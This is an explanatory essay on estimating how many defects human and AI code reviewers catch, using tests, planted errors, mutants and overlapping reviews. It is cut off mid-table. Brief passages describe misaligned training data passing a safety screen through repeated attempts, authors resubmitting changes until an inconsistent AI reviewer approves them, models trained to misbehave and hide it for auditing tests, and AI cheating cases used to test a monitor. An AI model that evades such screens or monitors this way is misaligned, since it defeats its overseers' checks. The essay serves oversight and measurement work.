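To see where this comes from, put the other 5% on a single failure rate, and let x be the chance that a system with that rate gets through n hours. (Spreading the 5% over several rates can't make the worst case any worse.) The chance that it gets through another 10n hours is x^10. After n clean hours, the chance of a failure in the next 10n is therefore

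0.05 × x × (1 − x^10) / (0.95 + 0.05 × x)

If x is close to 0, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed during testing. If x is close to 1, it probably won't fail in the next 10n hours either. The chance of failure is highest at x ≈ 0.78, where it is 3.6%. The engineers can therefore be at least 96.4% confident that the system will run for another 10n hours without failing, even if they don't know the failure rate. An observer who started out knowing nothing would be 9% confident.

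Only 1.4 percentage points of that 96.4% came from the tests. The engineers were already 95% sure that the system had no faults, and a system without faults never fails. Over only the next n hours, the tests help somewhat more, and confidence rises to 98.7%. If the engineers start out only 10% sure that the system has no faults, the chance of failure within the next n hours is 52% in the worst case, which is about as bad as knowing nothing.

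So the prior needs good evidence, and a record of past successes provides less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded on all n products so far, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes that is only 92%, and the calculation assumes that the next product is similar to the others.

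For a language model, 95% confidence in "no faults" would be very hard to defend, since developers regularly see their models make mistakes. The method is better suited to the simple guards that Bloomfield and Rushby would put around an AI component. They also describe using it in stages. If a new system will run for only 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing without failures can be enough to release it, given the prior. A first year without failures then supports more hours of operation in the second. Early users face more risk per hour than later ones, and the approach works only if future conditions resemble past ones, so a software update can undermine it.

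### Passing on a later attempt

The odds rule assumes one verdict per item. If a reviewer with 90% recall judges each submission independently, and an author can resubmit the same defective change until it passes, the chance that the reviewer objects five times in a row is 0.9^5, or 59%. The change therefore has a 41% chance of passing within five attempts.

For a team that sees only the final approval, the reviewer's recall is now 59%. With a prior of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the chance of a defect is 2.7% after a pass on the first attempt and 9.3% after a pass within five attempts. As the number of permitted attempts grows, the multiplier approaches 1, and a pass eventually provides almost no evidence of safety.

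AI reviewers can give different verdicts on the same change, so resubmitting a rejected change unaltered may get it passed. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past pull requests from 12 open-source Python projects. Half contained issues that human reviewers had raised, about 950 in total. When the same model was run five times, only 27 issues turned up in all five runs, although most of the models tested found well over 100 in a single run. Many of the issues concerned design or readability, where opinions differ, so the inconsistency may be smaller for clear bugs.

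An author who revises the work after each objection can pass review more often than one who relies on chance, because the objections show what the checker notices. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) found that training data that makes a model misaligned can get past a safety screen, given enough attempts.

Honest authors also resubmit as a normal part of review, fixing what the reviewer found and sending the change back. This works if the reviewer found every issue, but Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers often find only some. One of their stronger reviewers, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 38% of the issues in changes with one issue, 24% in changes with two and 12% in changes with four, or roughly half an issue per change in each case. An author who fixes the one reported issue in a change with four may pass on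 the next attempt with three issues left.

A team can correct for this only if it records every attempt. Four objections followed by an approval are quite different evidence from a single approval, particularly if the code hardly changed between attempts.

### A second checker

When one checker isn't good enough, people often add another. Suppose that each of two checkers catches 60% of defects, and that an objection from either one stops the change. If their misses are independent, 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of defects get through. If their misses overlap more, so that the second checker catches only a fifth of the defects the first missed, 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, get through.

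If the prior chance of a defect is 20% and we ignore false alarms, that chance falls to 9.1% after a pass from the first checker alone. It falls to 3.8% after passes from two independent checkers, and to 7.4% if the two checkers overlap. The overlapping checker still helps, but much less than a team would expect from its 60% recall.

Checkers can overlap in this way without copying each other or having anything in common. Littlewood and Strigini, writing about separately developed programs, point out that some inputs are simply harder than others. The same reasoning applies to defects. Let m be the chance that a checker misses a particular defect. If two checkers have the same m for each defect and judge it independently, both miss it with probability m². Across all defects,

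average of m² = (average of m)² + variance of m

The usual calculation leaves out the variance, so it is too optimistic unless every defect is equally hard to find. Suppose half of all defects are easy and every checker finds them, while each checker has a 20% chance of finding each of the hard ones. Each checker's recall is then 60%. The first checker misses only hard defects, so the second finds only a fifth of those, and both miss 32% of all defects.

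Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the independence assumption on programs. Engineers had proposed having separate teams write versions of the same important software and letting the majority decide each output. Some also proposed running two versions side by side and treating an output as correct whenever both agreed, so each version checked the other. Both ideas depend on the versions failing on different inputs.

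Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more, checking its answers against another well-tested program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. A program with that failure rate would pass 200 random tests about 14% of the time.

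Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight of the programs failed at once. Some of the mistakes were ones that several people would naturally make. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different answer after rounding. More than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero.

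Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not generalize, because they had used one problem and fairly short programs, and most of the students had little professional experience. They concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that multiple versions are useless.

Even if a team's own tests show no shared failures, rare ones can remain. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably still show no joint failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

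### Shared errors among AI models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents instead of students, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

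Changing the programming language or the agent often didn't change which inputs caused failures. Of 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had some failures, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

Ron and colleagues also tried majority voting in every possible group of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they consider strong evidence that the technique is useful. The average is a little misleading, though, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of all single-program failures, and voting is good at removing an outlier like that. Voting did much less about the shared mistakes. The worst groups still failed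 on 419 inputs, while all but a few of the single programs had failed on 429 or fewer.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in a broader test of 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all the programs came from one model, voting produced less than 30% of the gain expected from independent failures. Using different models therefore helps, but their failures are still far from independent.

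Similar errors also appear when models answer questions or judge answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict. The correction is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. The measure has the form

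(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The similarity measure is 0 for models with unrelated mistakes and 1 for models that always agree. Unlike some earlier measures, it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* also reports that mistakes overlap more between more accurate models. In one case, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

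Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to mark answers by 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test that the researchers marked with an answer key.

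This suggests that an AI code reviewer may have lower recall on code written by a similar model. If the model that wrote the code misunderstood how a function behaves, a reviewer with the same misunderstanding will miss the resulting bug. Recall measured on human-written bugs would then overstate the reviewer's recall on that model's code. These experiments used exam-style questions, so they don't show how large the effect is in code review.

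A larger panel of AI judges helps less than its size suggests. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries roughly as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes (2026)* measured a correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would never be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A team that saw nine approvals would have had no warning about any of the 51.

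*Agreement Overstates Evidence (2026)* found less overlap in another panel, where ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Varying the model family or the style of the instructions did not remove the shared errors.

People make correlated errors too, as Knight and Leveson's students did, but AI models' errors may be more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from other research that used different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

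### Pooling several reviews

The value of several checkers also depends on how a team combines their verdicts. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* tested 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. The majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed, they usually chose the same wrong answer, so the majority could outvote the few that were right.

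A review can avoid this by acting on any single objection, but then false alarms add up. If each checker objects to 10% of sound changes, and the false alarms are independent, two checkers stop 19% of sound changes and ten stop 65%. Someone then has to work out which objections point to real problems.

As a compromise, Zeng and colleagues ran an AI reviewer ten times on each change and had the same model combine the ten reports into one, leaving out points that seemed wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small model from 2025, recall rose from 13.9% to 30.4%. The share of findings that were correct stayed at about 17%, so false alarms roughly doubled along with correct findings. Most of the benefit came from the first five reviews.

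If each run had an independent 13.9% chance of finding each issue, ten runs together would have found 78% of the issues. Some of the shortfall may come from correct findings that the model dropped when it combined the reports. But much of it probably comes from issues that the model almost never finds, which more runs do little to catch.

Pooling works because a reviewer's verdicts are inconsistent, and an author can exploit the same inconsistency by resubmitting. Suppose a team runs a reviewer with 90% recall five times, and it judges each attempt afresh. A defect gets through once in 100,000 cases if the team acts on any objection, but 41% of the time if it accepts any approval.

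Neither figure applies to defects that the reviewer can't recognise at all. To find those, a team needs a checker that works differently, and the most useful measure of a candidate is the share of the current reviewer's missed defects that it finds. A candidate with an overall recall of 40% that finds half of the missed defects is more useful than one with a recall of 60% that finds a fifth of them.

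## Measuring recall with known defects

Each of these calculations requires a figure for recall, which a team can get only by testing its checker on defects it already knows about. The idea is much older than AI code review. Operators of SAGE, a US air-defence system, watched radar screens for aircraft that rarely appeared. The system added simulated aircraft to the screens, which kept the operators alert and showed how many they caught. In 1970, the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg suggested secretly adding errors to programs in the same way, a technique now known as bebugging or error seeding. Harlan Mills of IBM then turned it into a way of estimating how many errors remain in a program.

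### The procedure

To measure a reviewer's recall, a team can:

1. State the property, such as "This change lets no outsider read customer records."
2. Collect defects that it has confirmed without using the reviewer.
3. Mix them with similar items that are sound.
4. Remove anything that shows which items are defective, and give the reviewer its usual instructions and context.
5. Write down what will count as a find.
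6. Run the reviewer and score the results.
7. Report recall for each type of defect, with an interval, along with the false-alarm rate.

The sound items are necessary because a reviewer that objects to everything has a recall of 100%. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) used 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The two modules in each pair had the same specification, but only one worked, and each AI reviewer saw one module at a time. GPT-4.1 caught 98% of the faulty modules but also rejected 59% of the correct ones, which a test with only faulty modules would not have shown.

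Hiding the answers from reviewers takes some care. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on past changes that had introduced bugs. They deleted the later history from each copy of the code, since it contained the fix, and restricted internet access. They also didn't tell the reviewers that there was a bug.

The test items should contain about as many defects as ordinary work does. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the recall of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, on C code fell from 94% with one vulnerability per file to 46% with nine. A team that planted nine errors in one file to save time could therefore greatly underestimate its reviewer's recall on ordinary work.

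Measured recall can also depend on what counts as a find. In Mahmud's test, Llama 3.3 70B objected to 74% of the faulty modules but identified the actual defect in only 41%. If any objection blocks a change, the model's recall is 74%. If an engineer checks each objection and overrules the mistaken ones, its recall is closer to 41%.

Measured recall also depends on how many of a reviewer's comments are counted. For bugs that people had caught before merging, the best reviewer in Yang and colleagues' test identified the bug in its first comment 48% of the time, in its first five comments 80%, and in its first ten 86%. A team should count only as many comments as its engineers will read.

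Measured recall also depends on how many attempts the model gets. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave models three attempts at each of six publicly known bugs. To succeed, a model had to identify the location, the root cause, how an attacker could trigger the bug and what harm could follow. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts (28%), but it found three of the six bugs (50%) at least once. A team that runs its reviewer once per change should use the per-attempt figure.

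### What the counts support

Suppose a team plants 50 defects and its reviewer finds 30. The estimated recall is 60%, but the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% interval of 46% to 72%. With a prior of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the chance of a defect after a pass could be anywhere from 7% to 13%. The team would need to plant roughly 370 defects to get within about five percentage points of the true recall.

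Suppose the reviewer also finds 12 defects that nobody planted. If it finds 60% of these too, the total number of unplanted defects is

12 / 0.6 = 20

and 8 are left. The interval for recall alone allows totals from about 17 to 26, which means that between 5 and 14 are left.

If the reviewer finds no unplanted defects, the same formula gives a misleading estimate of 0 / 0.6 = 0. A reviewer with 60% recall would miss all three defects 6.4% of the time (0.4^3) if there were three, so the team can't rule out at 95% confidence that three remain.

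A perfect score, like a clean test record, supports only a limited claim. Finding 20 defects out of 20 supports a recall of at least about 86% at 95% confidence, because a reviewer with 86% recall would find all 20 only 4.9% of the time (0.86^20). To support a recall of at least 95%, the reviewer would have to find 59 out of 59.

Results for separate types of defect are even less certain. The 50 planted defects might break down like this:

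| Type | Planted | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple | 40 | 28 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| Subtle | 10 | 2 | 20% | 6% to 51% |
| All | 50 | 30 | 60% | 46% to 72% |

If half of the defects in the team's real work are subtle, the reviewer's recall on that work is about 45%, just below the interval for the whole test. A team that cares mainly about subtle defects should plant more of them, even if they are rare in its real work.

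These intervals also treat the defects as independent, which they often aren't. For example, 63 of the 174 bugs in Pereira and colleagues' test came from one project, the web framework Django. A reviewer that understood Django well would do better on all 63.

### Where known defects come from

A team can get known defects from several sources, and each tends to leave something out:

| Source | How the team knows about the defect | What it tends to leave out |
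|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Someone put it there | Mistakes that the person planting them wouldn't think of |
| Program mutations | A tool changed working code | Wrong algorithms and misunderstood requirements |
| Past defects found later | Someone reported or fixed it | Defects that nobody noticed or bothered to fix |
| Models trained to misbehave | Researchers trained the behaviour in | Behaviour that develops unintentionally |
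| Replayed incidents | People investigated what happened | Unnoticed incidents and new kinds of failure |

Past defects have the major advantage of being real mistakes, but researchers usually have to filter them. Pereira and colleagues started with 500 bugs and kept 174. They dropped bugs that they couldn't trace to a single pull request and bugs that an AI model judged a reviewer couldn't infer from the code. This makes the test fairer to the reviewers but probably removes many of the hardest bugs, so a reviewer's recall on all 500 could well be lower.

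Measured recall also depends on who found the past defects. Yang and colleagues collected some bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and others that were discovered only afterwards. Counting the first five comments, the best AI reviewer found 80% of the bugs caught before merging and 64% of those discovered later. All ten models did worse on the later discoveries. The lower figure is more relevant for a team that already has human reviewers and wants to know what an AI reviewer would add.

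Models trained to misbehave, like those in AuditBench, are useful for testing auditing agents because the researchers know what the auditor should find. But a behaviour trained in on purpose may leave clearer traces than one that wasn't, or be harder to elicit if the researchers also trained the model to hide it. So it is difficult to know whether recall on these models is higher or lower than it would be for defects that emerged during ordinary training.

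Replayed incidents, such as the cheating cases that UK AISI used to test its monitor, avoid this artificiality. But people are more likely to notice obvious incidents, so the ones they collect may be easier to catch than the full range. A recording also can't show how an agent would have responded if the monitor had stopped it halfway through.

### Estimating the total from overlapping reviews

A team can also learn something about recall without planting any defects, by having two people review the same code separately. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way: they catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of a second catch have marks. For reviews, *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) describes this capture-recapture method using the number of defects each reviewer found and the number they both found:

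total = A × B / C

Suppose the first reviewer finds 24 defects, the second finds 20, and 16 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 16 of the first reviewer's 24 defects, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer also found two-thirds of all the defects, the total is 20 / (2/3) = 30. Together they found 24 + 20 − 16 = 28, so about two are left.

This estimate depends on the first reviewer's list being a fair sample of all the defects. If there are another 15 defects that neither reviewer can recognise, the counts and the estimate of 30 stay the same, but the true total is 45. The first reviewer's recall would then be 53% instead of the estimated 80%.

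The estimate can be badly wrong even if every defect can be found. In the earlier example of overlapping misses, each checker found all the easy defects, which made up half the total, and a fifth of the hard ones. With 100 defects, two such reviewers find 60 each on average, with 52 in common, and 68 between them. The formula estimates a total of 69, which implies that about one defect remains to be found, but the actual number is 32.

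Statisticians have developed versions that allow for this. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them into four kinds, according to whether some defects are harder to find than others and whether some reviewers are better than others. One popular version for defects of varying difficulty, the jackknife, uses the number of defects that only one reviewer found. With k reviewers, its simplest form is

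total = distinct defects found + (k − 1) / k × defects found by only one reviewer

In the example, four reviewers would find about 80 distinct defects, including about 20 that only one of them found. The estimate is then 95, much closer to the true 100. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four reviewers as the minimum for suitable estimates. But a defect that no reviewer can find doesn't affect the counts, however many reviewers there are.

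Sometimes a team cares less about the number of remaining defects than about the chance that a user will run into one. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) estimates this chance by dividing the number of defects seen only once by the number of users observed. If six defects each affected exactly one of 200 users, the estimate is 6 / 200, or 3%. In simulations, the average estimate was always at least as high as the true value. The method works for users who resemble the earlier ones, but not for an attacker deliberately looking for new defects.

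### From known defects to unknown ones

To use a measured recall as the recall on unknown defects, a team has to assume that:

1. The known defects are real, and the sound items are sound.
2. The checker examines test items as it examines ordinary ones.
3. The scorer correctly decides which defects the checker found.
4. Within each type, the known defects are as easy to find as the unknown ones.
5. The team knows roughly how common each type is among the unknown defects.

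If all of this holds, recall on the unknown defects is the sum, over all types, of

(share of unknown defects of that type) × (measured recall on that type)

Labels are wrong surprisingly often. Mahmud originally had 120 pairs of modules, but in six of them the "faulty" module was equivalent to the correct one and failed only because of how the simulator worked. Reviewers that passed those six modules were right, but these passes made up half of the apparent misses. When recall is high, even a few bad labels can account for a large share of the misses.

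Yang and colleagues checked 40 of their bugs by hand and judged 37 of them valid. If 5 of a team's 50 supposed defects are harmless and the reviewer finds 30 of the 45 real ones, its recall is 67%, not the 60% the team would calculate from all 50.

It is harder to establish whether the checker behaves normally during a test. People who know that someone has planted errors will probably look harder. SAGE dealt with this by adding simulated aircraft during ordinary shifts, so operators had no separate test to prepare for. A software team could likewise plant occasional errors among its normal changes, as long as it lists them and removes them all before release. An AI reviewer may still recognise a planted error as a test.

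### Scoring with an AI judge

Researchers often use an AI model to decide whether a reviewer's comment describes the known defect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how the judge's mistakes distort the score. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of true finds (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of misses (its specificity). If a reviewer's true recall is 20%, the judge will on average report

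0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

or 42%. A reviewer that found nothing would score 30%, and one that found everything would score 90%. If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for them:

true recall = (reported recall + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With this judge, a reported recall of 60% becomes (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%.

The team has to estimate the judge's error rates from examples that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. If the team uses 50 true finds and 50 misses, Lee and colleagues' method gives a recall interval of about 22% to 75% for the reviewer that appeared to find 30 of 50 defects. With a perfect judge, the interval would have been 46% to 72%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the labelled set is small, and that a judge's error rates can differ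 between the models it scores. A team comparing two reviewers should therefore label some comments from each.

Many judges do better than this invented one. Yang and colleagues used the majority vote of three AI models, which agreed almost perfectly with human labels on a sample of 40 reviews. Pereira and colleagues' main judge matched the majority of three developers on only 71.7% of 60 comments, but the developers often disagreed with each other, and the judge also had to decide whether comments were useful, which is more a matter of opinion. When Pereira and colleagues gave the same comments to three different judges, the judges largely agreed on how to rank the reviewers but not on the exact scores.

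### Do mutants stand in for real defects?

The assumption that known defects are as easy to find as unknown ones has been studied most in mutation testing. A tool makes a small change to working code, such as replacing > with >= or deleting a statement. Each altered version is called a mutant, and a test suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it detects.

*What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) explains the two hypotheses behind mutation testing. The first is that competent programmers write code that is close to correct, so their mistakes are small. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests that detect all the simple faults will also detect more complex ones.

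Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, aren't defects because they behave the same as the original program, so no test can detect them. For example, in a loop that counts up by one from zero, changing "stop when i equals 10" to "stop when i is at least 10" makes no difference. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) examined 65 AI-written mutants that a set of tests had missed. Nine were equivalent, while 49 had serious bugs in unusual cases.

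*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) looked for the coupling effect in 357 real faults from five Java programs. For each fault, the researchers compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed it. They counted the fault as coupled to mutants if adding that test also caught new mutants, which happened for 262 faults (73%).

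Better mutation rules might have helped with another 32 faults. One programmer, for instance, had searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last, and the standard rules don't swap similar functions. The researchers could see no suitable rule for the remaining 63. In 37 of these, the programmer had used a wrong algorithm and had to modify or rewrite it.

The result is weaker than the coupling effect. It shows that tests exposing a real fault often catch extra mutants, but a different test could catch those mutants and still miss the fault.

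Just and colleagues also found that test suites with higher mutation scores tended to detect more real faults. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) argued that much of this correlation was due to size, since larger suites catch more mutants and more real faults. In their data, the correlation was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when suites varied in size, but roughly 0.05 to 0.20 among suites of the same size. Only about 1% of mutants behaved much like the real fault. Even so, the suites with the highest mutation scores often detected noticeably more faults than random suites of the same size, so mutants can still help developers improve their tests.

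*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which shares four authors with the 2014 study, replies that comparing test suites of equal size is a mistake. Developers raise a mutation score by adding tests, so size and score increase together, and random suites of equal size don't resemble anything developers would build. The paper proposes directly estimating how likely a test suite that catches all the mutants is to detect a given fault.

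A recall measurement needs evidence that a checker that finds 90% of mutants also finds about 90% of real defects, and neither side of this dispute provides it. A correlation can show only that the suite with the higher mutation score is probably better.

Mahmud compared how often AI reviewers missed real bugs and mutants in the same 42 chip designs. Across 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). They were about three times as likely to miss a real bug, even though recall was similar, at 94.4% for real bugs and 98.2% for mutants. The exact ratio is uncertain because the 504 verdicts come from only 42 designs, but ten of the 12 models missed more real bugs than mutants. Mutants may be easier to catch because they often change a single visible symbol, while an AI-written bug is part of code that otherwise looks right.

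Other comparisons of artificial and real defects have had mixed results. *Using controlled numbers of real faults and mutants* (Paterson, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2018) found that real faults were harder than mutants for reordered test suites to detect quickly. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants were similar to real faults, while errors planted by hand seemed harder to detect. A team therefore can't estimate recall on real defects by lowering recall on artificial ones by a standard amount. Low recall on mutants is still a useful warning, since a reviewer that misses one-symbol errors is unlikely to do better on complicated ones, but high recall on mutants is much weaker evidence of how well the reviewer detects real defects.

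There is less evidence for neural networks. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) states that nobody had previously studied systematically how well mutants represent real faults in these systems. Real faults are also hard to obtain. One group the paper cites could reproduce only 52% of the faults in existing collections.

### Defects that a model has already seen

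An AI reviewer can also find known defects more easily than unknown ones because it has memorized them. Past bugs in public projects often have public bug reports and fixes, and these may be in the model's training data. Even a new mutation in a popular file may be easy to spot if the model has memorized the original.

Yang and colleagues repeated their test on 800 changes from a company's private code, which the models could not have seen in training. Performance was up to 25.5% lower. Some of that drop may be because the models remembered public code from training, but the private code was also harder. Only 22.8% of its bugs were visible in the changed lines themselves, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The private repositories were also far larger, and understanding them may have required specialised knowledge. The comparison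 can't separate these causes, but a team with private code can't assume that a public score will carry over.

A better test for memory is to compare how often a model finds bugs whose fixes became public before its training ended and bugs whose fixes became public after. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *PROBE*, giving AI agents copies of 20 public projects from January 2025. Maintainers fixed 2,457 bugs in those projects over the next 18 months, and the study checked which of these the agents could find. The agents were no more likely to find bugs with earlier fixes, which suggests that memory played little part, at least if some of the fixes appeared after the models' training ended.

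### When the unknown defects are different

*PROBE* also shows how different known and unknown defects can be, since the agents and the maintainers mostly found different bugs. No agent found more than 21% of the bugs that maintainers fixed, and more than 90% of each agent's findings matched none of those bugs. But a panel of AI judges examined a sample of the unmatched findings and confirmed 84% as real bugs.

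The agents' findings and the maintainers' fixes differed partly in the types of bug. Local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19% of the findings and 10% of the fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. If this were the only difference, a team could correct for it by weighting recall by bug type.

But the difference persisted within each type. Runs of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than they did with the maintainers' fixes. Capture-recapture can therefore greatly overestimate recall. If two runs of a model find 100 bugs each, with 50 in common, the formula estimates a total of 200 bugs and a recall of 50% for each run. But if each run is 6.3 times less likely to find a bug of the kind maintainers fix than one the other run found, its recall on the maintainers' kind is about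 8%.

The maintainers' fixes also overrepresent bugs that users noticed and that someone thought worth fixing, so a recall of 20% on them doesn't mean that an agent finds 20% of everything wrong with the code. For a safety decision, the team needs to choose known defects that resemble the ones it most wants to prevent, which may not be the most common or the easiest to collect.

A team can also get an upper limit on recall from its own records, without assuming that known defects resemble unknown ones. Suppose a reviewer correctly identified 30 defects last year, and people have since found another 20 in changes it approved. Its recall on last year's changes was at most 30 / 50, or 60%, because any undiscovered defects would lower the figure. The limit falls as people find more defects, so a reviewer will tend to look better on last month's changes than on changes that have been in use for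 years.

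## How many known defects human and AI reviewers find

Journal editors have measured the recall of human reviewers. In a trial published in 1998, Godlee and two colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the medical journal BMJ had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses, a recall of 25%. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

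The researchers mainly tested whether reviewers did better when they didn't know who had written the paper, or when they had to sign their reports. Neither made a detectable difference. One of the trial's five groups didn't know it was taking part in a study, and there were no statistically significant differences between the groups. This is only weak evidence against the worry that people look harder when they know about a test, because the other groups knew about the study but presumably not about the planted errors.

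*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial with 607 BMJ reviewers. Each reviewer received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%.

Some of the reviewers received training after the first paper, either face to face or from a self-taught package. The two trained groups then found averages of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group, but the advantage was gone six months later. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at 10 studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may help reviewers detect errors slightly better.

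Reviewers often reached the right verdict even though they missed most of the errors. In the comparison after training, 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the paper. It had nine major errors, and any one of them could give a reviewer reason to object. A reviewer with an independent 24% chance of finding each error has a more than 90% chance of finding at least one of the nine, but only a 24% chance of finding the error in a paper that has just one. An editor who judged reviewers by how often they rejected papers with many major errors would therefore overestimate how well they screen out papers with a single serious mistake.

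These trials count the errors reviewers wrote down, and reviewers may notice more than they write. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from one of the BMJ studies recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. Richard Smith, the BMJ's editor at the time of the studies, replied that he doubted many reviewers had done this.

In Schroter and colleagues' study, reviewers who rejected a paper listed more errors than those who wrongly failed to reject it. This suggests that the main reason for the low counts was not that reviewers stopped once they found a fatal error, because then those who rejected the paper should have listed fewer. The error that reviewers found most often was a flaw in how a study assigned patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40%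 of those who didn't.

### When defects are rare

The BMJ's test papers contained far more errors than ordinary submissions should. This matters because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

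Fleck and Mitroff repeated this kind of experiment in 2007 and found that the effect mostly went away if people could correct their last answer. So some of the misses came from people answering "no" too quickly out of habit. But Wolfe's group found that the effect persisted in harder searches even when people could correct their answers.

Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

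Reading code is a different task from searching an image, so these figures don't apply directly to code review. But if the effect also occurs there, a test where half the changes are bad will overstate the share of bad changes an engineer catches in an ordinary week. An AI reviewer with no memory of earlier reviews can't get used to finding nothing the way an engineer can, though its training or instructions might still lead it to expect few defects.

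### AI reviewers on one known bug per change

The AI reviewers in Pereira and colleagues' test each examined 174 past changes to public Python projects, every one of which had a known bug. The researchers used four models, each in two ways. In the first, the model read the change once and wrote its comments. In the second, it then reread its own review, looked for bugs it had missed and revised its comments. They also tested Gemini Code Assist as Google sells it. Three other AI models judged the comments, and these are the averages of their scores:

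| Reviewer | Known bugs found in one pass | Known bugs found after revision | Useful comments after revision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 72.6% |
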